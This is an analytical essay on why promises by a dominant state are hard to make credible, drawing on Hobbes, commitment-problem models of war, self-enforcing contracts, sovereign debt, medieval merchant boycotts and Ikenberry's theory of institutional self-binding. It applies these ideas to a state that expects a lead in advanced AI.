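# Binding a hegemon when no authority stands above it

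## Why is a promise from the strongest state hard to believe?

A hegemon is a state far stronger than all others, with no authority above it. Its promises are hard to believe because no court can force it to keep them, and no single rival can punish it enough to make it do so. Its agreements therefore hold only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it.

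Research on advanced AI has added a new case of this problem, in which a state expects to build, well before anyone else, AI systems that outperform people at nearly all cognitive work. Its rivals become afraid, and some consider sabotage or war while they still can. To calm them, the leading state promises to share the gains or not to use its lead against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the promise not to use the lead, with the United States as the leading state. Its adversaries fear what the paper calls "trampling", the use of an AI lead to destroy another country's sovereignty. In Patell and Guest's account, the United States would make the promise for its own benefit, since a preventive war against a near-equal would do it serious harm even if it won.

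The leading state has a good reason to make a promise before its lead arrives, but that reason disappears once its rivals can no longer start the war that the promise was meant to avert. The leader can also then do things that it could not do when it gave its word. The officials who made the promise may have been sincere, and their government may still find years later that it would gain by breaking it. This problem is called time inconsistency, which means that a plan that is best when it is made is no longer best when it has to be carried out. Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, lists it among the few mechanisms that can lead fully rational states to fight.

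### Hobbes on covenants and sovereigns

The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of this difficulty in *Leviathan*. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words", he wrote. Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other side will follow, because words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed unless people also fear some power that can coerce them. Hobbes thought two things could strengthen a bare promise, fear of the consequences of breaking it and pride in appearing not to need to break it, but he considered such pride too rare to rely on. His remedy was for people to agree among themselves to hand their strength to a sovereign, either one man or one assembly, which would frighten them all into keeping their agreements.

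Hobbes's remedy does not cover the sovereign's own promises. The subjects covenant with one another and not with the sovereign, so Hobbes concludes that the sovereign has no covenant to breach. If some subjects alleged a breach anyway, no judge would stand above both sides, and the dispute would be settled by force. The sovereign cannot bind itself by passing a law either, because it can repeal the law whenever it becomes inconvenient. Hobbes writes that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". He meant this as a defence of absolute government, but it also implies that people who have to rely on the sovereign's word cannot enforce it.

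A hegemon is not a sovereign in this sense, since other states have not authorised it to act for them. Hobbes himself compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning that no authority can police agreements between states. Anarchy in this sense is compatible with long periods of peace and a great deal of law. Still, a hegemon has the same problem as a sovereign when it makes a promise, because anyone who might judge it in breach is either the hegemon itself or someone it can safely ignore.

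### The commitment problem

Anarchy does not by itself explain why a deal should fail. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) objected that writers who blamed war on the lack of a world government had not explained what stops states from reaching a settlement. Because war is destructive, under broad conditions some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon found two convincing explanations for why they might still fail to agree. States may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both prefer fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and cannot prove that it will keep its word.

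Shifts in power create a particularly clear case of this problem. The following example uses Fearon's set-up with illustrative numbers. Two states divide an income of 100 a year. Each values next year's income at nine-tenths of this year's, so the whole stream, continued for ever, is worth 1,000 today. A war costs each side 100, and the winner takes the entire income from then on. Each state would have an even chance of winning a war this year, but from next year one of them would win with a probability of 80 per cent.

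Fighting now is worth 400 to each state (half of 1,000, less the cost of 100). A permanent equal split would be worth 500 to each, so both prefer it to war. By next year, however, fighting will be worth only 100 to the declining state (a fifth of 1,000, less 100), and it will accept any division that gives it at least 10 a year. The rising state can then demand 90 a year, despite having promised to take only 50. The declining state can foresee this. Even if the rising state gives up all of this year's income to prevent war, the declining state gets 100 now and 10 a year afterwards, worth 190 in total, which is less than the 400 from fighting now.

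| Outcome, valued this year | Rising state | Declining state |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split, kept for ever | 500 | 500 |
| War this year | 400 | 400 |
| Declining state takes all of this year's income, then the rising state reopens the split | 810 | 190 |

The declining state therefore fights, which hurts the rising state too. The rising state ends up with 400, but it would have had 500 if it could have made a promise it couldn't break. This is why a rising state may sincerely want to bind itself and may look for ways to do so.

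A rising state can credibly promise only what it will later have reason to honour, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out the most that this allows. Next year the rising state will not settle for less than it could get by fighting, which in the example is 700 (four-fifths of 1,000, less 100). Let V be the value of the whole income stream, M the rising state's value from fighting, and δ the weight a state puts on next year relative to this one. The most the rising state can credibly offer is this year's income plus δ(V − M), or 100 + 0.9 × (1,000 − 700) = 370. The declining state can get 400 by attacking, so even the most generous credible offer is not enough.

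The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the rising state's chance of winning had grown only to 55 per cent, waiting would have been worth 415 to the declining state even if it later faced the hardest demand it would accept, and the peace would have held. Powell shows that, in general, bargaining breaks down when the change in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus that the two sides save by not fighting. He finds the same mechanism in models of coups and long civil wars. He also discusses a model by Fearon in which each territorial concession strengthens the state that receives it. The two states never fight if every small concession adds only a little strength, but they may if one concession, such as control of a mountain pass, adds a lot at once.

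Fearon's two historical cases suggest that such distrust matters, though other causes were at work in both. In 1939 Stalin wanted a few small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad if a European war came. The Finnish government refused, and one of its main reasons was that it did not trust him to take the islands without using them to press for more. The Winter War followed. In 1914 a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans might have calmed Austrian and German leaders, but Fearon judges that it was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. A stronger Russia would have pushed harder there whatever its wider intentions. He thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but not that it produced the First World War by itself.

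In Fearon's model, each state understands the other's motives perfectly and those motives never change, so the distrust comes entirely from the situation. Real governments have further reasons for doubt. Patell and Guest point out that officials leave office, and that those who stay may want different things once overwhelming power is within reach, a difficulty they call type shift. Making sacrifices to show goodwill does not remove the doubt either. A government that secretly plans to dominate its rivals gains even more from their patience than a restrained one does, so it will make the same sacrifices and wait.

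### Sharing and refraining

One of the two promises in the AI case is to transfer money, technology or access, usually in instalments. The recipients notice a missed instalment and can respond before the next one is due. The other promise is to refrain from taking something, such as territory or another government's independence. Keeping it may require no sacrifice for years at a time, and the obligation never ends.

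A breach also does different damage in the two cases, because a state can respond in kind when its debtor misses a payment but not when the debtor absorbs it. Repeated dealing can sustain an agreement when each side would lose more from the end of cooperation than it would gain from a single breach, but only if the victim survives to end the cooperation. Fearon illustrates the exception with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to an open gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, future dealings cannot make them safe, because the one who trusts wrongly is dead.

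Economic growth complicates both promises. Patell and Guest note that sums that look very large today might seem trivial after an AI-driven boom. A hegemon could then easily afford a fixed transfer, but also any fixed penalty for breaking its word, including a penalty for seizing what it had promised to leave alone.

### Great and total inequality

Hobbes built his argument on the premise that people are roughly equal, in the sense that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. He relies on this premise when he answers a character he calls the Fool, who asks why anyone should keep a covenant when breaking it pays. The Fool is thinking of a gain so large that it lets the winner disregard "the power of other men". Hobbes replies that nobody can count on reaching that position. In a condition of war, no one can hope to survive without confederates,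 and others will not accept a covenant-breaker as a confederate except by mistake.

That reply works as long as everyone needs confederates, but it fails against someone who does not. This is the difference between great and total inequality. Under great inequality, the hegemon would win any straightforward contest, perhaps easily, but the weaker states have some leverage because they can still withhold or damage something it would miss. Under total inequality, nothing they could refuse or do would leave the hegemon worse off. A state can be a hundred times stronger than its neighbours without the inequality being total, if it wants their ports or minerals and cannot get them as easily by force.

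In the numerical example, the declining state keeps 10 a year after the shift only because fighting would still be worth something to it. If the rising state's chance of victory were 90 per cent instead of 80, fighting would be worth nothing to the declining state (a tenth of 1,000, less 100). Its share would then fall to nothing, even though it would still win one war in ten. A weaker state can thus lose its whole share even while able to resist, if it expects no net gain from fighting.

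Writers on AI use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would come close to total inequality. In the definition that Patell and Guest adopt, such a lead lets one state get the outcomes it wants, whichever kind of power is involved, and hold that position indefinitely. Because its lead would last, the state would not share the Fool's remaining worry that he may need friends later. Writers disagree about whether AI could confer such an advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *The Free World Must Prevail*, expects whoever leads on superintelligence to hold a decisive military advantage, while *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that any lead over close competitors would be large enough. Even a state with such an advantage might fall short of total inequality, since it could still gain more from willing partners than from subdued ones.

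Short of that extreme, three theories suggest why a much stronger state might keep its word. Economists who study self-enforcing contracts argue that a party keeps a contract as long as the future dealings it would lose by breaking it are worth more to it than what it would gain. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that a dominant state can win the cooperation of weaker ones by limiting its own freedom of action through rules, shared decision-making and treaties, which is known as institutional self-binding. David Lake, also a political scientist, describes a relational hierarchy, in which weaker states accept a stronger one's authority over some matters in return for order and restraint. In such a hierarchy, the stronger state has to respect the limits of its authority to keep it.

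## How does an agreement hold without an enforcer, and how much leverage does it need?

A wholesaler who delivers bad fish saves money that day and loses a customer. If the customer's future orders are worth more than the saving, the wholesaler delivers good fish, and neither needs a court. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) turned this reasoning into a general definition. Each party decides for itself whether to continue, and stops only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the present value of the gains it expects from continuing. No outsider decides whether someone has broken the agreement, assesses the damage or imposes a penalty.

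The injured party's only recourse is therefore to end the agreement once it discovers the breach. Telser (1987) makes this point in a book chapter also titled *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, which opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep faith when doing so would be against his interest. Even such a ruler may find it in his interest to keep faith.

### The largest promise a hegemon can keep

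We can use Telser's comparison to work out how much a hegemon can credibly promise. Suppose it earns c in each year that weaker states cooperate with it, for example by trading or opening their ports. If they withhold cooperation and resist as far as they can, it can get at most d a year, including anything it seizes. It has promised to pay them s each year. They cooperate first, and the hegemon then decides whether to pay. If it ever fails to pay, they stop cooperating for good.

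With δ again standing for the weight on next year's income, an income of x a year for ever is worth x/(1 − δ) today. The condition for keeping the promise follows in three steps:

1. Keeping the promise yields c − s every year, which is worth (c − s)/(1 − δ).
2. Breaking it yields c once, because the hegemon keeps the transfer, and d in every later year. This is worth c + δd/(1 − δ).
3. The hegemon pays as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives c − s ≥ (1 − δ)c + δd, which simplifies to s ≤ δ(c − d).

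The largest transfer that can last is therefore s = δ(c − d). Here c − d is the weaker states' leverage, or what the hegemon would lose each year if they withheld or punished as much as they could. This loss is weighted by δ because it starts only in the year after the breach.

| Case (δ = 0.9) | c | d | Largest lasting transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 80 | 18 |
| Ten times richer, equally dependent | 1,000 | 800 | 180 |
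| Ten times richer, hardly dependent | 1,000 | 998 | 1.8 |
| Force pays better than cooperation | 100 | 110 | none |

At the starting point, a transfer of 18 leaves the hegemon indifferent between honoring the agreement and defaulting. Honoring it leaves the hegemon 82 a year, which is worth 820. Defaulting gives it 100 now and 80 a year afterwards, which is also worth 820. If it had promised 25, honoring the agreement would be worth only 750, so it would default.

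The third case is the important one for a hegemon whose economy is growing quickly. With an income of 1,000, it could pay 18 far more easily than before, but it can credibly promise only a tenth as much as when it was poor. The result depends on how much of its income relies on other states, here 2 out of 1,000, and not on its total income.

In the last case, the hegemon does better by taking ports and mines than by trading for their use, even after allowing for resistance, so no transfer can last. A promise simply to leave others alone can't last either, because the hegemon would lose 10 a year by keeping it and get nothing in return.

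These figures are upper limits. Where a transfer of 18 is credible, any smaller transfer is credible too, and so is an outcome in which nobody cooperates, so the formula cannot predict what the parties will agree on. It also assumes, generously, that the weaker states notice a missed payment at once and that all of them respond. If they took three years to discover it, the hegemon would get three years of cooperation without paying, δ³ would replace δ in the formula, and the largest credible transfer would fall from 18 to about 14.6. The model also treats the hegemon as a single decision-maker that cares only about income and has a constant δ. A government that thinks mainly about the next election might have a much lower δ, and at 0.5 the largest credible transfer would be 10.

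### When the leverage may not last

So far c and d have been constant. The commitment problem arises because they may change, and the effect depends heavily on what the parties know about the timing.

Suppose everyone knows that the leverage will vanish in ten years. In the last year before that date, the hegemon has no reason to pay, because nobody will be able to hurt it afterwards. The weaker states foresee this, so they will not provide costly cooperation that year for a payment that will never arrive. Since the hegemon will lose their cooperation anyway, it risks nothing by defaulting a year earlier. The same reasoning applies to the year before, and so on back to the present. Game theorists call this unravelling. Rasmussen (2006) gives the textbook version for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither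 betrays than if both do. If the players know which round is the last, they will betray each other in that round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

An uncertain date is much less damaging. Let p be the chance that the leverage will disappear before next year, given that it exists now. The weaker states can then punish a breach only with probability 1 − p. If the leverage disappears, the hegemon's income will be the same whether or not it paid, so only the case where the leverage survives affects its decision. This replaces δ with δ(1 − p), and the largest transfer becomes δ(1 − p)(c − d). With p = 0.2, it falls from 18 to 14.4.

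Leverage that will last only five years on average can therefore support a transfer of 14.4, while leverage known to end after exactly thirty years supports nothing. Governments seldom know such dates, so strict unravelling is probably rare. But uncertainty helps less if everyone can see the danger growing. Suppose cooperating costs the weaker states 10 a year, so they need at least 10 in return. Once p rises above four-ninths, the hegemon can no longer credibly promise that much. If the parties can foresee the year in which p will pass this level for good, they know that cooperation will end by then, even if the leverage survives, so the agreement unravels backward from that year.

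Both calculations assume a single outcome once the leverage is gone, and unravelling also requires a single outcome in each year when there is no longer a future payment to expect. If several stable outcomes were possible, some better for the hegemon than others, and its earlier conduct affected which one occurred, it would still have a reason to behave well. Cooperation could then survive even with a known final date. Whether a hegemon without rivals would be in that position depends on the particular case, which the model does not determine.

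### Why the hegemon's terms improve

The order in which the parties receive their rewards also affects how easy an agreement is to keep. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studied a relationship in which one party is bound by the current agreement and the other can take its benefits and renege. He looked at efficient self-enforcing agreements, which cannot be improved for one side without making the other worse off or giving someone a reason to break them. All of them eventually reach the terms that are best for the party able to renege.

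If one party might renege, postponing its reward while keeping the present value the same gives it more to lose in the meantime and leaves the other side no worse off. The two can then cooperate on a larger scale. In one of Ray's examples, a lender advances working capital to a borrower who could keep the proceeds. The early loans are small, and the borrower hands over everything they produce. The loans then grow, and eventually the borrower repays only the loan and ordinary interest and keeps the rest.

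A hegemon is in the borrower's position, so an efficient agreement would have it pay most at the beginning and enjoy better terms later. In the first numerical case, a transfer of 18 a year forever is worth 180 today. The hegemon could just as credibly pay 100 this year, about 89 next year, and nothing after that, which would leave it no further payments to default on. But the weaker states would then have to keep cooperating without payment, which they would do only if cooperation at least covered its own costs. A promise to share the gains from advanced AI after they arrive puts the largest payments last, when the hegemon has the least to lose by withholding them.

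Ray's result has exceptions. The original division can last indefinitely if both parties are patient enough that the temptation to renege never limits what they can do together. The drift also disappears if the bound party can replace its partner without loss, but a hegemon is hard to replace. For larger groups, Ray conjectures that the terms will drift towards whichever members find it easiest not to comply.

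Weaker states may also be unable to commit themselves. Thomas and Worrall (2010), in *Dynamic relational contracts with credit constraints*, analysed two partners who both invest in a joint project and can each grab part of the proceeds. They found that at most one partner has its rewards postponed, and that the initial division of the gains determines which one. The relationship then settles into the arrangement with the greatest joint gain that the partners can sustain. If that arrangement is not fully efficient, both partners are on the point of reneging. So when neither side can commit, the hegemon's terms will not necessarily improve over time.

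### Would the weaker states carry out the punishment?

The threat behind the formula is to end cooperation forever, which would also hurt the weaker states. Once the hegemon has broken the agreement, both sides might prefer to forget the breach and start again. If the hegemon expects to be forgiven, the threat will not deter it.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubted any agreement that rests on punishments of this kind. If the parties could negotiate cooperation at the start, they should be able to negotiate a return to it after a breach. Farrell and Maskin argued that a punishment is believable only if the innocent party does at least as well during it as under the original agreement.

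In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can punish cheating in a way that both are willing to carry through. In one version, each player gets 2 when both cooperate and 0 when both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 3 and the other gets −1. A player who has cheated must cooperate for several rounds while the victim betrays, and then normal cooperation resumes. The cheater accepts this because it is the only way back to mutual cooperation, and the victim has no reason to end it early because 3 is better than 2. If the players are patient enough, every division that gives both of them more than mutual betrayal can survive renegotiation.

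Cooperation is harder to sustain in other games. Two firms that compete on price can share a monopoly profit only if each gets at least nearly a third of it. With a more lopsided split, any punishment of the firm with the smaller share also cuts the other firm's profits. In a variant of stone, scissors, paper, the players cannot sustain any cooperation.

Relations with a hegemon resemble the prisoner's dilemma in this respect as long as it can pay compensation. In the first numerical case, suppose the hegemon skips a payment of 18. The weaker states could refuse to cooperate the next year until it paid 38, which is that year's 18 plus 20 for the missed payment with interest. If the hegemon refuses, it gets 80 a year, worth 800. If it pays and returns to the old terms, it gets 62 that year and 82 a year afterwards, which is also worth 800. It gains nothing by defaulting, because the 20 it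 owes next year is worth the 18 it kept. The weaker states do better by insisting on payment than by forgiving the debt, so the objection does not change the limit of 18. This remedy works for missed payments, but not for a state that the hegemon has already absorbed.

### When the hegemon can replace its partners

Research on government debt raises a more serious doubt. Courts can seldom make a sovereign state repay, yet governments borrow large sums from foreigners. In *Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) found that, under fairly general conditions, lending to small countries has to rest on direct sanctions that creditors can impose, not on a reputation for repayment. They therefore argued against the natural explanation that governments repay because a default would leave them unable to borrow in the next bad year.

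Their argument is that a country can default and use the money it would have repaid to insure itself. Suppose its debt has reached its highest level and it owes 100. It defaults, deposits the 100 with a foreign bank or insurer, and arranges to draw on the deposit in bad years and add to it in good ones. The deposit protects the country as its creditors used to, and the country now earns interest instead of paying it. Being cut off from new loans is therefore no punishment. Lenders can foresee this, so they will not lend on reputation alone.

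For a hegemon, d therefore depends partly on what it can buy or build with the transfers it withholds. A hegemon that relies on foreign minerals this year may lose little when trade ends if the money it saves will pay for mines or substitutes at home. Only things that the hegemon cannot replace in this way give the weaker states lasting leverage. Bulow and Rogoff's own remedy is also less promising here, because creditors who can sanction a small debtor may be unable to sanction the strongest state in the world.

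Kletzer and Wright (1995), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, replied that Bulow and Rogoff had let one party make binding promises, because the bank in their model always returns the country's deposit. If no authority stands above any of the parties, the bank could keep the money, and the country would be foolish to deposit it.

In Kletzer and Wright's model, lending survives even though nobody can commit and the parties may renegotiate at any time. When the debtor defaults, its lender suspends all payments until the debtor makes a large enough payment to restart the relationship. If a second lender steps in on easier terms, the first lender can wait until the debtor's repayment to the second falls due, then offer the debtor a fresh start for a smaller sum. The debtor accepts and leaves the second lender unpaid, a principle Kletzer and Wright describe as cheating a cheater. Other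 lenders can see this coming, so they stay away from a debtor in default.

The history they cite fits this account fairly well. Defaults on foreign loans in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries rarely ended the relationship and usually led to renegotiation. Creditors often received less than their contracts promised, but on average their returns compared well with those on their own governments' debt. Barry Eichengreen and Richard Portes also found that creditors and their governments were reluctant to interfere with a defaulter's trade, which counts against the view that sanctions alone made debtors repay.

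Still, the reply helps less with a hegemon than with an ordinary debtor. Kletzer and Wright assume that goods cannot be stored, so a country can protect itself against bad years only through someone else's promise. A hegemon can stockpile fuel or build its own factories without trusting a foreign bank. Bulow and Rogoff's conclusion stands where the hegemon can replace its partners by its own efforts. If it can replace them only by finding new partners, the new ones have to worry that it will cheat them too, so the original partners keep some leverage.

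### Merchants and rulers

The formula treats the weaker states as one actor, but medieval merchants had to learn to act together. A ruler might promise to protect foreign traders, then confiscate their goods once they arrived or let his subjects rob them. Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast modelled this problem in 1994, and Greif's chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* presents the model and the historical evidence.

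A merchant acting alone can threaten never to return. This threat may protect him while trade is small and each visitor matters to the ruler, but it fails once trade reaches its most profitable level. An additional merchant then adds almost nothing to the total, so the ruler loses almost nothing when one stays away. The figures below illustrate this for a city whose trade is worth 100 when 100 merchants visit and would not grow if more came.

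| Merchants who stay away | Yearly trade lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 |

Each merchant carries goods worth 1 on average. If the city robs one of them, it gains up to 1 now and loses trade worth 0.01 a year. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, that loss has a present value of 0.09. A hundred separate threats of 0.01 add up to 1, but the hundred merchants acting together could deprive the city of 100.

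Word of mouth is not enough to combine the merchants' small threats into the large one. In the model, which has very many small merchants, honest dealing at the most profitable level of trade still fails if the number who hear of an abuse is only a fixed multiple of the number abused. The ruler can also divide the merchants by mistreating a few of them. Those who remain become more valuable to him, which makes their rights more secure and gives them less reason to join a protest.

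When a guild can call a general boycott, the ruler has to weigh what he gains by cheating a merchant against the average value of a merchant's future business, which is substantial, instead of the value of the last merchant to arrive. But some merchants may break the boycott. With few traders left, each is worth a great deal to the city again, so the city can offer a boycott-breaker excellent terms and he can believe that it will honour them. Greif concludes that a guild may need power over its members as well as the ability to coordinate them.

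Bruges provides the best evidence, because the same city treated organised and disorganised merchants differently. In 1280 most of its foreign merchants, angry at repeated abuses, moved their trade to Aardenburg. They returned after two years with a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards and ignored those of the Germans. The German office in the city, the Kontor, had authority only over merchants who were there, so it could not stop others from coming during a boycott.

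The German towns gained that power over the next few decades. When merchants from Bremen refused to join an embargo of Norway in 1284, the other towns shut Bremen out of every Kontor. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges by themselves, and this time the city kept to the agreement. Trade flourished for about fifty years. Another dispute then led the league of German towns known as the Hansa to organise a new embargo in 1358. Bruges tried to break it by offering trade privileges to Cologne, but Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

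Organisation did not always work. Genoa embargoed Tabriz, in Persia, after its ruler confiscated Genoese goods in 1340. Four years later he promised compensation and good treatment. The merchants returned, but they were robbed again and many of them died. A later ruler who wanted the Italians back could not give them guarantees they would believe, so both sides lost the trade.

Economists also disagree about what made the successful boycotts hold. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that guilds had to be able to restrict membership but did not need to discipline members. On either view, separate complaints from merchants were not enough, and someone had to control who took part in the trade.

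States that want to hold a hegemon to its word face the same difficulties, perhaps in a worse form. The guilds were based outside the ruler's territory, where he could not dissolve them. A hegemon may be able to threaten or buy off the members of a weaker coalition one at a time, as Bruges tried to do with Cologne. Keeping them from acting together may be the easiest way for it to reduce their leverage.

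A strong party that needs others to trust its promises has a reason to help them organise. Medieval rulers gave foreign merchants the right to hold assemblies and elect their own consuls, even where the merchants could not force them to. Greif suggests that French kings similarly built up bodies through which their creditors could act collectively, so that people would lend to them. A hegemon might likewise tolerate or even encourage a coalition that could punish it, as long as the cooperation it gained was worth more than the freedom it gave up.

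The weaker states' unity thus determines how much of their potential leverage they can use, and the difference can be enormous, as it was for the hundred merchants. But unity cannot raise their leverage above c − d, which already assumes that everyone withholds as much as possible. Against the hegemon that has an income of 1,000 and can secure 998 alone, even a boycott with no defectors supports a transfer of only 1.8.

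## Why would a dominant state bind itself through institutions?

The repeated-dealing model explains what keeps a promise in force, but not why a state at the height of its power would make one. To answer this, G. John Ikenberry studied what victors do after great wars, when the old rules have collapsed and one state is suddenly much stronger than the rest. In *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2001), he compares this new strength to a windfall. The winner can use it to dominate the other states, prevailing in each dispute as it arises, or it can abandon them and go home. It can also try to turn its advantage into a lasting order that weaker states support willingly, but then it has to convince them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them.

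A victorious state has reason to build an order largely because it expects its advantage in power to shrink as others recover. In his preface to the 2019 edition, Ikenberry describes the choice as an investment, in which the victor uses some of its surplus power to secure future benefits. The institutions it sets up may go on producing policies it likes after its lead has narrowed. They also make the order easier to maintain, because states that accept it need less coercion. In exchange, the victor submits to rules and shared decisions that limit how it can use its power today.

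Weaker states have a less obvious reason to agree. If they expect the leader to decline, they could wait for better terms. Ikenberry argues that they need benefits soon, while they are rebuilding, and that the rules partly protect them in the meantime. He adds that they may be able to revise the bargain as power shifts. That possibility makes the bargain more attractive to them but reduces what the leader can hope to lock in.

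Ikenberry compares a successful settlement to a constitution. Under a constitution, the winner of an election cannot use its victory to rule forever, so the losers can safely accept defeat. He calls this limiting the "returns to power". An international order is partly constitutional in this sense if its institutions stop the strongest state from making a temporary advantage permanent. He presents this as an ideal type and says that no postwar settlement has fully matched it.

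### Lock-in, voice and openness

A leading state would most like to commit other states to predictable policies while remaining free to act as it chooses. Ikenberry says the United States tried roughly this after 1945, but that the institutions it created inevitably limited its own power somewhat too. In 1965 Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators that the country had more than 4,300 treaties and international agreements, each of which limited its freedom of action. Rusk thought the country gained freedom overall, because it could predict what other states would do. Ikenberry quotes this testimony in *Getting Hegemony Right* as a statement of the bargain.

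Ikenberry thinks the European Coal and Steel Community may be the best example of such binding. France feared a revived Germany, so it sought joint control of the coal and steel industries that Germany would need to rearm. Joint control made it harder for Germany to prepare for war on its own. No institution has given other countries comparable control over American arms production, so the United States has bound itself in a much weaker sense.

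Institutions also give weaker states a voice, meaning regular opportunities to influence what the leader does, both in joint bodies such as NATO and in the leader's own capital. In his 1990 bestseller *Agents of Influence*, the political analyst Pat Choate described how Japanese ministries and companies were paying lobbyists to influence policy in Washington. Choate thought this a scandal, but Ikenberry considers it one of the great strengths of American hegemony, because governments that can influence decisions in Washington have less reason to organise against the United States. In *The Nature and Sources of Liberal International Order* (1999), Deudney and Ikenberry call this a "penetrated" hegemony, which gains legitimacy by giving others access and a share in decisions.

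Lobbying of this kind requires an open political system. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make more credible commitments than other states because foreign governments can watch them make policy. A free press and competing parties help those governments judge how serious a democracy is, and the separation of powers makes it harder for one leader to turn on them suddenly. He compares the United States to a large company that attracts investors by following accepted accounting rules.

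The British historian J.M. Roberts was less sure. In *Pushing Restraint* (Roberts, 2001), a review of the book, he recalled that nineteenth-century European statesmen often complained that England's parliamentary governments could not bind their successors. The elections that make a democracy's policy visible can also replace the people who made the promise. Other states can therefore see what an open government intends now, but they may learn little about what the next one will do.

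Ikenberry's last mechanism is meant to address this problem by making institutions hard to leave. As states trade and plan together, breaking away disrupts more of what they do. Groups inside each country also come to depend on the arrangement and resist leaders who want to abandon it. If both effects grow with time, a new government could easily leave a one-year-old institution but might find it very hard to leave a thirty-year-old one.

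### The settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945

Ikenberry tests these ideas on three postwar settlements and finds that leading states made increasingly elaborate use of institutions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain's foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, tried to keep the great powers together through their alliance and regular conferences. The powers also discussed a general guarantee of one another's security, but this failed because they could not make binding commitments. Tsar Alexander I of Russia's foreign policy was so personal and eccentric that others could hardly rely on it. Ikenberry concludes that the lack of democracy limited how far these states could bind themselves.

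In 1919 the leading Western victors were democracies. Woodrow Wilson proposed the League of Nations, and European leaders wanted to draw the United States into a commitment to their security. Ikenberry thinks an institutional bargain was within reach. He blames its failure mainly on Wilson's stubborn convictions and poor use of American power, made worse by conflicts of interest among the allies. The United States never joined the League. Roberts adds that rapid demobilisation made a bargain harder, because much of America's military power was gone when the peace talks had barely begun.

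The settlement after 1945 went much further than the one in 1919. Between 1944 and 1951, the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods institutions for international finance, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. The country produced about 45 per cent of the world's output in the late 1940s and was far stronger relative to its partners than it had been in 1919. Western European governments were eager for commitments that would restrain the United States and keep it involved. Ikenberry argues that the main parties could believe each other's commitments more readily because they were democracies.

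Ikenberry attributes most of the differences to two conditions. Binding goes furthest when the gap in power is wide and the states involved are democracies. The comparison cannot show how much each condition contributes, because in 1945 the widest gap coincided with democratic partners. The Soviet threat also arrived at about that time. Ikenberry calls it critical in overcoming American doubts about permanent commitments, although he believes that cooperation went well beyond what the threat required.

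The 1945 settlement also left out the state with the most reason to fear American power. Roland, a historian who reviewed the book for *American Diplomacy*, notes that Ikenberry describes two postwar orders. In one, the United States and its partners settled disputes among themselves by agreed rules. In the other, they contained the Soviet bloc with traditional instruments of power. Glaser (2019) makes a related criticism of the idea of a liberal international order for focusing too much on relations among members and too little on their relations with outsiders. A hegemon might keep its word to its allies for decades without giving a rival any reason to trust it.

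The end of the Cold War offered a better test, because it removed the Soviet threat and left the United States further ahead than before. Many realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, expected its alliances to weaken and its former partners to balance against it by arming or forming alliances to offset its strength. Instead, NATO survived and took in new members. Ikenberry takes this as support for his theory, but other explanations also fit. William Wohlforth argued that the United States was too strong for balancing to work. If so, its partners would not have balanced against it even if institutions had not restrained it.

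### Does a bigger lead make binding easier?

Ikenberry argues that a leader far ahead of other states is more able to lock in an order, because it can give up gains now for larger ones later and has more to offer in return for lasting agreements. He also argues that weaker states have more to fear from such a leader, so they have a stronger wish to limit its power.

In the repeated-dealing result, the transfer that a hegemon can credibly promise depends on how it gets ahead. It can promise more if it grows richer while staying just as dependent on weaker states, which fits Ikenberry's claim. The result can seem to contradict that claim because a hegemon that gets ahead by needing weaker states less also leaves them with less leverage, and so can promise less. The United States in 1945 was rich but still dependent, because it needed weaker states' cooperation to get the open world economy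 and the allies against the Soviet Union that it wanted.

The two theories also differ over whether d, the most the hegemon can secure without cooperation, changes over time. The formula assumed that d stays the same from year to year, while Ikenberry's victor expects it to fall. Suppose the victor gets 50 a year from a shared order, after subtracting what it gives up through restraint. With δ at 0.9, this is worth 500 today if the order lasts forever. If it could instead dominate the others and take 60 a year forever, that would be worth 600. But domination would be worth only 450 if the others' resistance reduced its gains by 15 a year, or about 460 if its lead ended after ten years and left it with 20 a year from then on.

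| Value of domination today (the shared order is worth 500) | Lead ends after ten years | Lead lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance costs the leader 15 a year | 363 | 450 |
| Resistance costs it nothing | 461 | 600 |

With these numbers, the leader prefers the shared order if it expects to decline or if it needs the others' consent to avoid damaging resistance. It abandons the order only when its lead is permanent and the others could do it little harm by resisting. Weaker states would then most want a promise, but the leader would have no reason to keep one. With other numbers, the leader might need both reasons to prefer the shared order.

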